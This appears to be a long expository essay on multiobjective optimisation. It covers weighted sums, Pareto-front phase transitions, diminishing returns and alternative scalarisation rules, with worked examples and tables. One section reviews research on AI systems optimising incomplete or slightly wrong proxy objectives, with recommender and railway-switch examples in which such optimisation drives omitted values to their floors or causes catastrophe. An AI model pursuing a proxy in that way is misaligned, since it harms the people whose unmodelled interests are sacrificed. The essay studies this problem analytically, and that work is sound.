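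The shift is gradual here only because of the penalty. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between option A at (10, 0) and option B at (0, 10). Without a penalty, it switches from always choosing B to always choosing A at $w = 0.5$. Now suppose the reference behaviour is to choose each option half the time, and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The best probability of choosing A is then $1/(1 + e^{10 - 20w})$, which rises continuously, from 0.12 at $w = 0.4$ to 0.88 at $w = 0.6$.

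### Kinks and jumps as phase transitions

Physicists call these kinds of change first-order and second-order phase transitions. In a first-order transition a quantity jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In a second-order transition the quantity changes continuously but its rate of change is discontinuous, as when a magnet heated to its critical temperature loses the last of its magnetisation.

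*A multiobjective optimization approach to statistical mechanics* (Seoane and Solé, 2013) applies this vocabulary to Pareto fronts, with the weight corresponding to temperature.

| Shape of the front | What the winner does as the weight changes | Type of transition |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth outward curve that covers every downward slope | Moves smoothly throughout | None |
| Outward curve that stops at an end before covering every slope | Stays at that end for a range of weights, then starts to move | Second-order |
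| Corner between two curved stretches | Moves to the corner, stays for a range of weights, moves on | Second-order at each end of the range |
| Inward stretch | Jumps from one side of the stretch to the other | First-order |
| Straight stretch | Jumps across it, with every point tied at one weight | First-order, with features of a critical point |

The slope of the front gives the weight at which each transition occurs. If the slope is $d$, a negative number, then

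$$w = \frac{-d}{1-d}.$$

For an inward stretch, $d$ is the slope of the straight line that bridges it. For the front $y = 1 - x^2$, the slope of −2 at (1, 0) gives the earlier value of 2/3. The polygon's edges have slopes of −1/4 and −4, which give 0.2 and 0.8. Because these edges are straight, the best option jumps to and from the middle corner, so that corner does not produce a second-order transition.

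At a fixed temperature $T$ and volume, a physical system in equilibrium minimises its free energy $U - TS$, a weighted sum of two objectives, low energy $U$ and high entropy $S$. Seoane and Solé show that the rules in the table reproduce ordinary phase transitions when applied to this sum. The geometry goes back to the 1870s, when Josiah Willard Gibbs represented the states of a substance as a surface.

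Seoane and Solé acknowledge that, strictly speaking, phase transitions belong to thermodynamics, where they involve fluctuations and systems so large that physicists treat them as infinite. If the list of designs is finite, the best option can't change continuously, so an apparently smooth shift is a series of small jumps.

### Wiring a network

Seoane and Solé (2015), in *Phase transitions in Pareto optimal complex networks*, tested this account on networks in which every node can reach every other. They gave weight $\lambda$ to the average path length, which is the average distance between two nodes along the network, and weight $1-\lambda$ to the cost of the links. They first divided each cost by its value for the complete network, which links every pair of nodes directly. Their short overview, *Multiobjective Optimization and Phase Transitions* (2015), lists the two costs in the opposite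 order, which would put $\lambda$ on link cost. But $\lambda$ must be the weight on path length, because the complete network has the shortest paths and is optimal when $\lambda$ is high.

In the simplest version, every link counts equally, and path length is the number of links crossed. Once every pair of nodes is at most two links apart, adding a link shortens the path between exactly one pair, from two links to one. Each added link therefore gives the same reduction in path length, so the front is a straight line. Below $\lambda = 0.5$ the best network is a star, in which one hub connects to all the other nodes, and above 0.5 it is the complete network. At exactly 0.5 every network on the front ties, including many that resemble neither.

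In the next version longer links cost more, but path length is still the number of links. With the nodes evenly spaced around a circle, there are two transitions:

- The complete network wins for every $\lambda$ above about 0.59. Below that value the winner begins to lose links, starting with the longest. This is a second-order transition at the end of the front.
- At $\lambda \approx 0.34$ the winner jumps. Dense networks that have lost their long links give way to a star, which needs some of those long links again. Intermediate networks are Pareto optimal but lie in an inward stretch of the front, so no weight selects them.

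These two values are estimates, because Seoane and Solé approximated the front with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and selects candidate networks. The values also depend on how the two costs are scaled, as any weights do.

When the nodes are scattered at random over a square, there is no jump. The complete network is best at weights above about 0.61. Below that, the best network loses links gradually until it becomes a star, which stays best from about 0.3 down to 0.01. The links between scattered nodes vary widely in length, so enough long ones remain to form the star without an abrupt rewiring. On the circle, the long links are nearly equal in length, so they drop out at nearly the same weight.

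The jump on the circle also disappears when Seoane and Solé measure path length by distance. The star then drops off the Pareto front, because going through its hub can mean a long detour. The best network changes gradually from the complete network to a nearly closed ring. The possible networks are the same in all these versions, so the jump depends partly on how one measures the objectives.

### A straight front in a model of language

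The other main example in Seoane and Solé is the conflict between speakers and hearers. In this model, which Ferrer i Cancho and Solé introduced in 2003, a language is a table of which signals can name which objects. Speakers make the least effort when a single signal, like "it", names everything, while hearers do so when every object has its own signal, because nothing is ambiguous.

The front is a straight line with a slope of −1, so the best language changes abruptly at a weight of 0.5 on the hearer's effort. The best language has one signal for everything below this weight and no ambiguity above it. Real languages are somewhere in between. At exactly 0.5, every language without synonyms ties for the best total. One of these has word frequencies that follow Zipf's law, a pattern found in human languages in which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank.

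This is suggestive, but the weighted sum does not explain why a real language would have a weight of exactly 0.5, or why its word frequencies would follow Zipf's law at that weight, when so many other possible languages have the same total.

In *Systems poised to criticality through Pareto selective forces*, Seoane and Solé (2015) consider a process that produces Pareto-optimal options without applying any fixed weights. They argue that if the front is straight, the result will always look as though something had tuned it to the critical weight. To test this, they counted each Pareto-optimal network once and fitted a statistical model in which a network becomes exponentially less likely as its weighted cost rises. The best-fitting weight was always 0.5 for the straight front, but for two other fronts it depended on an arbitrary scale in the model.

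The result for the straight front follows almost directly from the tie at a weight of 0.5, where all the networks on the front have the same weighted cost. The model therefore makes them equally likely, as the count did. A fitted weight of 0.5 is poor evidence that anything gave the two costs equal weight, because options spread along a straight front could also produce it.

### Smooth scores, abrupt designs

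If the objectives are continuous, the scores change gradually when the option does. But the option can jump even when the scores change gradually, since very different options can have similar scores.

De Weer and colleagues show this with a truss, a frame of straight bars that carries a load. They minimised its volume and its compliance (how much it gives under the load), and allowed three layouts, with two, four and eight bars. Each layout has its own "local front", and the overall front consists of the best pieces of the three. As the available volume falls, the best truss changes from a symmetric eight-bar layout to an asymmetric four-bar one, and then to a symmetric two-bar one.

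With the joints in fixed positions, the overall front has a gap at each change of layout. Each layout's local front ends when all the bars reach the minimum permitted thickness, and the next layout's front starts at a different compliance. When De Weer and colleagues let the joints move, the local fronts extended further and crossed, which made the scores along the overall front continuous. The layout still changed abruptly at each crossing.

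The best option under a weighted sum can jump even when the Pareto front is continuous. Where two outward-curving local fronts cross, the better parts of each meet in an inward notch. No weights select the points in the notch, so as the weights change, the best option jumps from one side to the other, and both its scores and its layout change abruptly. Reaching the points in the notch requires another method, such as gradually tightening a limit on volume.

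The minimum thickness causes these breaks. Without it, the eight-bar truss would remain the best layout throughout, and its bars would thin gradually. The more detailed structures in the study also have breaks, because holes in the material have to appear or vanish at a definite size.

### How a local search ends up on an inferior branch

So far we have assumed that the winner at each weight is the true maximum. Many solvers instead improve one design in small steps and stop at a local optimum, a design that is better than its neighbours but not necessarily the best overall.

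The inward curve $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}=1$ is an extreme case. At every weight strictly between 0 and 1, a small step away from either end lowers the total, so both ends are local optima. A search that starts at (0, 1) and reuses its last solution as $w$ rises stays there until $w$ reaches 1, although (1, 0) gives a higher total once $w$ passes 0.5. When $w$ then falls, the search stays at (1, 0) until $w$ reaches 0. Physicists call this dependence on the direction in which $w$ changes hysteresis.

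Seoane and Solé describe a narrower loop for the networks on a circle. As $\lambda$ rises, a second local optimum appears at around $\lambda = 0.2$ and becomes the better of the two by about $\lambda = 0.4$, but the old one does not disappear until about $\lambda = 0.57$. They calculated this from the weighted costs along the front. Whether a particular search gets stuck also depends on which changes it can make to a network in a single step.

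De Weer and colleagues encountered this problem when designing cantilevers, which are beams supported at only one end. They used a local solver to minimise volume and compliance at 100 evenly spaced weights, about 0.01 apart. In the run that allowed the finest detail, the solver found twelve families of similar designs and eleven designs that belonged to no family. At about 45% of the maximum volume, the designs switched from an eight-bar structure to a twelve-bar one, leaving a large gap, and at about 55% they switched back. The researchers attribute such switches to a lack of control over which local optimum the solver reaches. In a run with coarser detail, some designs were worse than others on both objectives. Their bars had partly come away from the edges of the permitted area, where the bars lay in better designs.

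Following one family of designs as the weights change avoids these erratic switches, but the search may stay with that family long after another has become better, because moving between families takes more than a small step. De Weer and colleagues traced three families and found that their local fronts overlapped and crossed, with different families best on different stretches.

The starting design also matters. A symmetric start nearly always led to a symmetric result, even where an asymmetric design was better. In one test, the structure had to resist a vertical load and a compressive load using at most 30% of the maximum material. An asymmetric design and then a two-bar truss outperformed much of the symmetric eight-bar family. In the region with high compliance under the vertical load, the weighted sum found only four designs, and other designs strongly dominated two of them.

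A jump in a solver's output may therefore come from the front or from the solver. Two checks can help to tell which. If the first score falls as its weight rises, at least one of the results isn't a true maximum, because the first score at the true maximum never falls as its weight rises. The same is true if an upward and a downward sweep of the weight give different totals at the same weight. Passing both checks is weaker evidence than failing one, since every run may have settled on the same inferior family.

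## How much influence a minor objective keeps

On three of the four fronts compared earlier, a weight of 0.1 gave the second objective no influence, rather than the tenth a reader might expect. The reason is easiest to see in the example of dividing a budget.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose a foundation splits a fixed budget between two programmes. A share $s$ goes to the first and $1-s$ to the second, and each programme's score is its share raised to a power $a$ between 0 and 1. Returns then diminish, because each extra euro adds less than the one before. The weighted sum is

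$$w s^a + (1-w)(1-s)^a.$$

At the best split, moving a euro from one programme to the other leaves the total unchanged, so the weighted gains from the last euro are equal:

$$w a s^{a-1} = (1-w) a (1-s)^{a-1}.$$

Rearranging gives the ratio of spending:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

The exponent $1/(1-a)$ magnifies any difference between the weights, and it grows without limit as returns approach linear.

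| Returns | Exponent | Major objective's share of the budget at $w = 0.9$ | The same at $w = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 90% | 60% |
| $a = 0.5$ | 2 | 98.8% | 69% |
| $a = 0.9$ | 10 | All but about 0.3 billionths | 98.3% |
| Linear | None | Everything | Everything |

Logarithmic returns correspond to letting $a$ approach 0. Of these cases, only logarithmic returns give an objective with a weight of 0.1 a tenth of the budget. With linear returns, each euro adds the same amount to whichever objective receives it, so the whole budget goes to the objective with the larger weight.

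At $a = 0.5$, which produces the quarter-circle front, the minor objective gets only 1/82 of the money but reaches about 11% of its own maximum, because the first euros are the most productive. The major objective loses 0.6% of its maximum. At $a = 0.9$, the minor objective reaches less than three billionths of its maximum.

The best split has only a slightly higher weighted total than giving everything to the major objective. At $a = 0.5$ and $w = 0.9$, the totals are 0.906 and 0.9.

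Returns can also diminish faster than logarithmically. *Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem* (2018) is about dividing a network's capacity among connection requests, where a request with weight $w_r$ and capacity $x_r$ adds $w_r x_r^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$ to the total. This is the same problem with $a = 1-\alpha$, so the ratio of two requests' capacities on a shared link is the ratio of their weights raised to the power $1/\alpha$. If two requests with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 share a single link and $\alpha = 2$, the minor request gets 25% of the capacity with only 10% of the weight. As $\alpha$ grows, the split approaches 50/50.

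With power returns, the minor objective always gets something, because the marginal return on spending on it grows without limit as that spending approaches zero. Other kinds of diminishing returns can leave it with nothing. Suppose spending $x$ units on an objective scores $\ln(1+x)$. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the minor objective gets nothing until the budget exceeds 8 units. It then gets a tenth of the excess, so a budget of 18 gives it one unit.

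### A robot that serves only the likelier goal

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) applies the same distinction to uncertainty about what someone wants. A robot on a short row of squares can move one square or stay where it is each turn. One possible reward function rewards every turn spent in the left-hand square, and another rewards every turn in the right-hand square. The robot assigns each a probability of being correct. If it maximises expected reward, these probabilities act as weights and the returns are linear, so it goes to the square more likely to be rewarded and stays there, even if the other is only slightly less likely.

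This looks like a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Armstrong argues that the robot's all-or-nothing policy is still reasonable. If both squares are equally likely to turn out more probable, someone who cares only about the right-hand square should prefer this policy before knowing the result. It gives them a 50% chance of getting all the turns, whereas shuttling back and forth would certainly give them less than half, because the robot wastes some turns in the middle.

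The argument depends on that even chance. Armstrong accepts that it fails when the correct reward function is likely to get the lower probability, for example because a learning system favours simple functions and human values are complicated. Someone who already knows their objective has the smaller weight also has no reason to agree.

Armstrong then makes the reward for another turn in a square fall slightly with each turn already spent there. The best policy now visits both squares infinitely often, whatever the two probabilities. This requires the reward per turn to fall towards zero, however slowly, because otherwise a turn in the favoured square could remain the better choice forever. But "infinitely often" is a weak guarantee. In the budget example with $a = 0.9$, the minor objective also always keeps a share of the money, but that share is less than a billionth.

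Armstrong concludes that people fear all-or-nothing results because they know that their own values have diminishing returns. Doubling the amount of friendship in the world, for example, would not make up for losing all fun. If so, a designer can avoid much of the problem by writing the diminishing returns into the objective. One commenter replied that the exact shape of those returns may be hard to infer. Under the budget formula, a wrong estimate can nearly eliminate the minor objective. If returns follow $a = 0.5$ but the designer assumes $a = 0.9$, then at weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the minor objective reaches about 0.002% of its maximum instead of 11%.

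### Choosing from a list with thin or fat tails

Often someone picks one project from a list instead of dividing a budget among several. In *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, niplav (2024) considers ways of helping wild animals that differ in popularity and effectiveness, and simulates such lists by drawing a random score for each of the two qualities.

When scores were normally distributed, the Pareto front was large and curved outward, so good compromises were available. Lognormal scores have fat tails, which means a few options score far above the rest. With these scores, the front curved inward and the extremes looked better. When one score was normal and the other lognormal, the front looked almost straight. For fat-tailed scores, niplav suggests a "barbell strategy" of taking one or more options that each do extremely well on a single objective.

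The outward curve follows from a 1988 theorem by Goodman about large samples from a normal distribution, which Davydov (2026) cites in *A counter-example linked to Gaussian convex hulls*. If you divide the scores of $n$ options by $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, the cloud of points fills out an ellipsoid as $n$ grows. For two independent scores with the same spread, the ellipsoid is a disc and the front is close to a quarter circle. On each objective, a balanced compromise then scores about 71% as far above the average option as the best option does.

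Lognormal scores are the exponentials of normal ones. By the same approximation, the best of a thousand options on either objective has a normal score of about 3.7, and the balanced compromise has about 2.6 on both. The lognormal scores are then roughly 41 and 14, so the compromise now reaches only 34% of the best score. With a million options it reaches 21%. Averaging the two extremes would give about 50%.

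Exponentiating the scores changes the shape of the Pareto front but leaves the same options on it, so fat tails matter only if the chooser values gains on the fat-tailed scale. Someone who thinks helping twice as many animals is twice as good should use the lognormal scores, but if they care about the logarithm of the number helped, they should use the logarithms of those scores, which give the rounded front.

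niplav assumes that the chooser cannot compare the two scores. A commenter on *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* objected that drawing both on one chart already compares them, and that other ranges for the axes would lead to other conclusions. This is partly right, because units affect which option wins but not which way the front curves. The commenter agreed that fat tails discourage compromise if the chooser's utility is roughly linear in both scores. They added that a chooser might want popularity only up to a point, which would remove its fat tail.

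Another commenter, rosehadshar, doubted that people can identify the best options. Their example was work on pandemics, judged both by ordinary health benefits and by how much it lowers the risk of human extinction. If nobody can tell a very good project from an outstanding one, aiming for an extreme may yield something mediocre on one objective and useless on the other. niplav replied that the argument probably still holds, since a person who aims for both objectives may fail to find options that are good on both.

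Suppose the two scores are independent and count equally, and someone picks at random from the options that pass a test. The table gives the average total of the two scores. The normal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the lognormal scores are the exponentials of the normal scores.

| Scores | Top 30% on one objective | Top 30% on both | Top 9% on one objective |
|---|---|---|---|
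| Normal | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Lognormal | 5.4 | 7.5 | 8.4 |

Only 9% of options are in the top 30% on both objectives, so compromising by choosing from these is as strict as specialising by choosing from the top 9% on one objective. Compromise is better for normal scores and specialising is better for lognormal ones, as niplav found. But specialising is better only if the chooser can recognise the top 9%. If they can only tell whether an option is in the top 30%, checking both objectives is better even when the tails are fat.

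The number of items selected also matters. *Thinking About Tradeoffs?* (Cunningham, 2023) studies cases where someone selects many items and their effects add up, such as the posts in a social media feed. If the items' scores are jointly normal, the Pareto front for the totals is exactly an ellipse. In Cunningham's simulations, other distributions gave egg-shaped fronts, including the Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. A funder who makes a thousand small grants therefore has better compromises available than one who must pick a single project.

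Cunningham's formula also shows how correlation between the scores affects a minor objective. Measure each score in standard deviations from the average item, let $v$ be the minor weight divided by the major one, and let $\rho$ be the correlation. The minor objective then reaches this fraction of its own maximum:

$$\frac{v + \rho}{\sqrt{1 + v^2 + 2v\rho}}.$$

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and no correlation, the minor objective scores 0.11, as on the quarter circle. At a correlation of 0.8 it scores 0.84, but it would score 0.80 even with no weight. Most of that high score is a by-product of pursuing the other objective, so it is poor evidence that the minor weight had much influence. At a correlation of −0.5 the minor objective scores −0.41, which is below the average item, and its weight only slightly offsets the effect of pursuing the other objective.

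### Buying each thing separately

In *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, Yudkowsky (2009) gives donors advice that resembles the barbell strategy. "Fuzzies" are the good feelings that come from helping, and "utilons" are units of good outcomes. He argues that a donor who seeks both from a single gift usually gets little of either.

The advice to a new billionaire is to spend on three things separately:

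- For good feelings, give $10,000 anonymously to a struggling student who is about to drop out.
- For status, give $100,000 to a fashionable charity and attend its press events.
- For good outcomes, calculate which charity does the most expected good per dollar and fund it until another becomes better.

Yudkowsky suggests spending at least 20 times as much on outcomes as on good feelings, and treats the smaller amount, at most 5% of the larger, as what it costs to stay motivated.

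Suppose the whole budget could buy either extreme from the earlier example, (10, 0) or (0, 10). Spending half on each gives (5, 5), which is better than a bundled option at (4, 4) but worse than one at (6, 6). The advice is therefore sound unless a bundled option lies above the straight line between the extremes.

Dividing the budget makes every point on that line available, including compromises better than any single option. This assumes the budget can be divided and half of it buys half of the result. A person can't divide one career or one vote. If half of the money buys only a quarter of the result, as it may when a project has high fixed costs, buying separately gives (2.5, 2.5), which is worse than even (4, 4). Diminishing returns make splitting the budget more effective. If the result grows with the square root of spending, each half buys 71% of the result, and the separate purchases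 beat (6, 6) as well.

Yudkowsky concedes that small donors cannot buy as efficiently as a billionaire and suggests they get their good feelings from cheap acts such as volunteering at a soup kitchen or holding doors open.

At Yudkowsky's ratio of 20 to 1, a charity that provided the same good feelings would have to do more than about 95% as much good per dollar as the best one to be worth choosing instead. Whether real charities fall below that threshold is an empirical question. Yudkowsky thinks that a large gift to a popular cause does orders of magnitude less good than the best option, but he gives no measurements. In the discussion of the barbell strategy, niplav cites an analysis that gives his view some support, having found the cost-effectiveness of charitable interventions to be weakly lognormal. Stefan Schubert commented there that he and Lucius Caviola recommend a similar split,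 between a highly effective charity and the donor's favourite.

### Leaving an objective out altogether

An omitted objective has a weight of zero. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens to such an objective when a powerful optimiser pursues the others. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, such as the diversity of a news feed or the well-being of its users, and a person's utility rises with each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

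Their first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have converged.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy that the system optimises. In the simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting value. True utility is highest, at 20, when every attribute is 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimising the proxy puts revenue and engagement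 quality at 7.1 each and the other two at 0, which gives a true utility of 14.1. Giving the omitted attributes a tenth of the others' weight would leave them at 0.7 each and raise true utility to 15.5.

The harm from leaving an attribute out of the proxy depends on how low that attribute can fall. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical reply to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, gives a two-attribute example in which this harm is easy to calculate. Utility is happiness $x$ plus beauty $y$, and the proxy counts only happiness. The resource constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, so there is a budget of 20 and each attribute grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it.

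| Weight on beauty | Floor for beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 or −10 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 0 or −10 | 4.2 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 0 | −10 | 4.3 | −10 | −5.7 |

With a weight of 0.1, beauty stays at 1 for any floor below 1. With no weight, it falls to the floor, however low that is, even though happiness can never exceed 4.33. A small weight can therefore prevent a very large loss when returns diminish quickly.

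Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem generalises the last row. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that resources permit and that reach that level is compact. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Under this condition, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility below any chosen level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. They also prove that if the condition fails, some incomplete proxy avoids this result.

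Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. Under two technical assumptions, the condition holds if each sensitivity never increases as its attribute grows and tends to zero. The diminishing returns that protect an objective with a small weight therefore also make it harmful to leave one out, because the gains elsewhere shrink while each further loss of the omitted attribute lowers utility by at least as much as the last.

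Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not imply that utility falls. In the two-attribute example with floors at zero, the condition holds, but utility rises from 4 to 4.2 in a world that starts at (2, 2). It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Passing $x + y$ through an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1 leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so the proxy is just as harmful as before, yet the condition no longer holds.

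Neth proposes two conditions instead. "Minimal Balance" requires that in every best state at least one omitted attribute is above its floor, so maximising the proxy never gives the best result. "Actual Balance" requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Together with the first theorem, Actual Balance implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it started. Actual Balance holds for a start at (3, 3) but not for one at (2, 2).

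Both conditions still hold under any rescoring of utility that keeps states in the same order, which is an advantage over compactness. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming the harm it is meant to explain. Whether losing an attribute would outweigh everything the proxy could gain is a factual question, and the answer will vary by case. Like the original theorems, Neth's results concern only the long run and do not predict when the harm begins.

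Neth notes that a proxy can also fail when it includes every attribute, because it may combine them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that catastrophic proxies of this kind can exist. They also study proxies that score only a few states wrongly. In one example, a system controls two railway switches. Its proxy matches the designers' judgement on three of the four settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, which causes a crash. A strong enough optimiser will choose that setting. These existence results show that a bad proxy could pass a test, but not that training is likely to produce one.

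Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a different model and find that, under certain conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a highly capable agent that pursues a fixed, slightly wrong objective causes a catastrophe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest that the robot could hold the omitted attributes constant, or that the person could keep changing the proxy as the world changes. In their model, doing both leads to the best possible state if the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes. Neth objects that this requires people to measure attributes they left out because they could not measure them. Neth's more modest proposal is to stop optimising when things start to get worse, which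 requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling.

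## Rules that reach compromises a weighted sum misses

A weighted sum never selects C from the options A at (10, 0), B at (0, 10) and C at (4, 4), because C lies below the straight line from A to B. The table compares an equally weighted sum with four other rules, three of which select C.

| Rule | A (10, 0) | B (0, 10) | C (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted sum, equal weights | 5 | 5 | 4 | A or B |
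| Smallest worst shortfall from (10, 10) | 10 | 10 | 6 | C |
| Highest product of the scores | 0 | 0 | 16 | C |
| Highest first score with at least 3 on the second | Fails | 0 | 4 | C |
| Strict priority for the first objective | 10 | 0 | 4 | A |

### Judging an option by its worst score

The worst-score rule, also known as the Chebyshev or Tchebycheff rule, needs a reference point $r$, a combination of scores at least as good as the best available on each objective. An option's shortfall on objective $i$ is $r_i - f_i(x)$. Each shortfall gets a weight, only the largest weighted shortfall counts, and the option with the smallest one wins:

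$$\min_x \; \max_i \; w_i\,\big(r_i - f_i(x)\big).$$

A and B each fall 10 short of (10, 10) on one objective, while C falls 6 short on both. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, C has the smallest maximum weighted shortfall whenever $w$ is between 0.375 and 0.625.

Any Pareto-optimal option can win under this rule, whatever the shape of the front. A particular option wins if each objective is weighted in inverse proportion to that option's shortfall on it, so that its weighted shortfalls are all equal. To have a smaller worst weighted shortfall, another option would have to score higher on every objective, which Pareto optimality rules out. In *Computing Tchebychev weight space decomposition for multiobjective discrete optimization problems*, Perini, Helfrich and colleagues give an example with three objectives and 69 points on the front. A weighted sum can single out only 20 of these points, whatever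 its weights, while the worst-score rule reaches all 69.

The rule can also pick a dominated option. An option at (4, 7) dominates C, but both fall 6 short on the first objective, so they tie at equal weights. The usual remedy, which *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023) credits to Steuer and Choo, is to add a multiple of the weighted sum of the shortfalls. The multiple has to be small. If it exceeds 2 in the example with A, B and C, the sum outweighs the largest shortfall and the rule can no longer pick C.

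With three objectives, even Pareto-optimal options can tie on worst weighted shortfall over a wide range of weights. For example, (4, 4, 7) and (4, 7, 4) have the same worst shortfall from (10, 10, 10) whenever the first objective has the largest weight. The small added sum then breaks the tie. Under a weighted sum, such ties occur only at exceptional weights.

The choice of reference point is a bigger difficulty, because it can change the winner. If the reference point moves from (10, 10) to (10, 20), the worst shortfalls at equal weights become 20 for A, 10 for B and 16 for C, so B wins. C can still win, but only with more weight on the first objective. A reference point that is too low is worse, because many versions of the rule measure the distance from it in either direction. With a reference point of (3, 3), an option at exactly (3, 3) would beat C, even though C dominates that option.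 The reference point also affects how evenly the selected points spread along the front. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) recommends adding a positive number to every cost for a more even spread, which has the same effect as moving the reference point further away.

Klemenc and Scagliotti describe a family of rules that raise the shortfalls to a power $p$ before adding them. A power of 1 gives the weighted sum, and the worst-score rule is the limit as $p$ grows. At equal weights, C beats A and B once $p$ exceeds about 1.36, but a compromise at (1, 1) would need a power above 6.6. On a straight front, any power above 1 can select each point between the ends individually.

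### Multiplying the scores

The product rule picks the option with the highest $f_1(x)^w f_2(x)^{1-w}$. A and B each have a score of zero, so C wins at every weight strictly between 0 and 1. The logarithm of this product is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, so the rule amounts to a weighted sum with strongly diminishing returns. (Bargaining theory uses the same product to divide gains between people.)

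The product rule, unlike the worst-score rule, can miss points on the front. Suppose instead that A scores (10, 1) and B scores (1, 10). A compromise at $(c, c)$ can then win only if $c$ is above $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16, which rules out an option at (3, 3) but not C. With a weighted sum, $c$ would need to be above 5.5.

Changing the units of an objective multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the winner stays the same. But the result can depend on where each scale has its zero. Adding 10 to all the original scores turns the products into 200 for A, 200 for B and 196 for C, so C loses. The same shift doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the options. Someone who uses the product rule therefore has to decide what counts as a score of zero. The rule also makes no sense for negative scores.

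Neither rule has the constant exchange rate of a weighted sum, either. Under the product rule with equal weights, one more point on the first objective is worth $y/x$ points on the second, where $x$ and $y$ are the current scores. That is one point at C and a quarter of a point at (8, 2). Under the worst-score rule, apart from the effect of the small added sum, only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall matters, so no gain on the other can make up for a loss on it.

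### Four formulas on two fronts

Even when a rule can reach a point, a person trying different weights may be unlikely to find it. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, Olaf Frommann tested this on the outward-curving and inward-curving fronts described earlier, both of which have known equations. He sampled each front at 10,001 points, varied one setting per formula from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, and recorded the best point each time.

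The four formulas were a weighted sum, the worst-score rule with a small added sum, a product rule and a fuzzy-logic formula. The product rule multiplied "desirabilities", each equal to 1 minus the square of a cost. The fuzzy-logic formula took a reference point on the front as its setting and used graded categories such as "tolerable", meaning close to that point, and "undesirable". Its main rule rated a result as desirable if both costs were tolerable.

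| Formula | Outward-curving front | Inward-curving front |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Reached points between the ends, but clustered near the ends | Only the two ends |
| Worst-score rule | Slight clustering near the balanced point | Nearly the whole front, fairly evenly |
| Product of desirabilities | Strong clustering near the balanced point | Clustered around the balanced point, avoiding the ends |
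| Fuzzy logic | Almost only near the balanced point | Nearly even over the front |

The weighted sum's solutions clustered near the ends of the outward-curving front because the front does not include every slope that the weights correspond to. According to the formula for the front, 52 of the 99 weights select one of its two ends. The product's solutions avoided the ends because one of the desirabilities is zero at each end, so the product is zero there too.

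The fuzzy formula's even spread on the inward-curving front is less impressive than it looks, because its setting already specified a point on the front. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the rule. When Frommann changed it to rate such results as tolerable, every setting gave the same end of the inward-curving front. Adding a rule against undesirable costs instead gave a narrow cluster around the balanced point. These results cover only two smooth fronts and one choice of the secondary settings, so they illustrate how the formulas can behave but do not establish a general ranking.

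### Minimum requirements and strict priority

The minimum-requirement rule maximises one objective and sets a limit on each of the others:

$$\max_x f_1(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_2(x) \ge t.$$

At $t = 3$, A fails, and C beats B by 4 to 0 on the first objective. C wins for any $t$ above 0 and up to 4, B wins for any $t$ above 4 and up to 10, and no option qualifies above 10. Setting $t$ to the second score of any Pareto-optimal option selects an option with the same scores, so this rule also reaches the whole front. Ties can again allow a dominated option to be selected, such as one at (4, 3) when $t = 3$.

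The textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* strongly favours this rule over the weighted sum, partly because a limit is in the objective's own units, which makes it easier to choose than a weight. Evenly spaced limits don't generally give evenly spaced points, but the spacing is usually much better than with weights. The rule also rejects an option that narrowly misses the limit, yet gives no credit for beating the limit by a wide margin.

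Strict priority, or lexicographic optimisation, maximises the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. It selects A, or B if the second objective has priority, and never C. It accepts any loss on the second objective for the slightest gain on the first, so an option at (9.9, 9) would still lose to A. A weighted sum can make the same choices if the scores come in steps. For example, if both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, it is enough to weight the first objective more than 10 times as heavily as the second. If the scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, there may be no weight large enough.

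### When a requirement has a price

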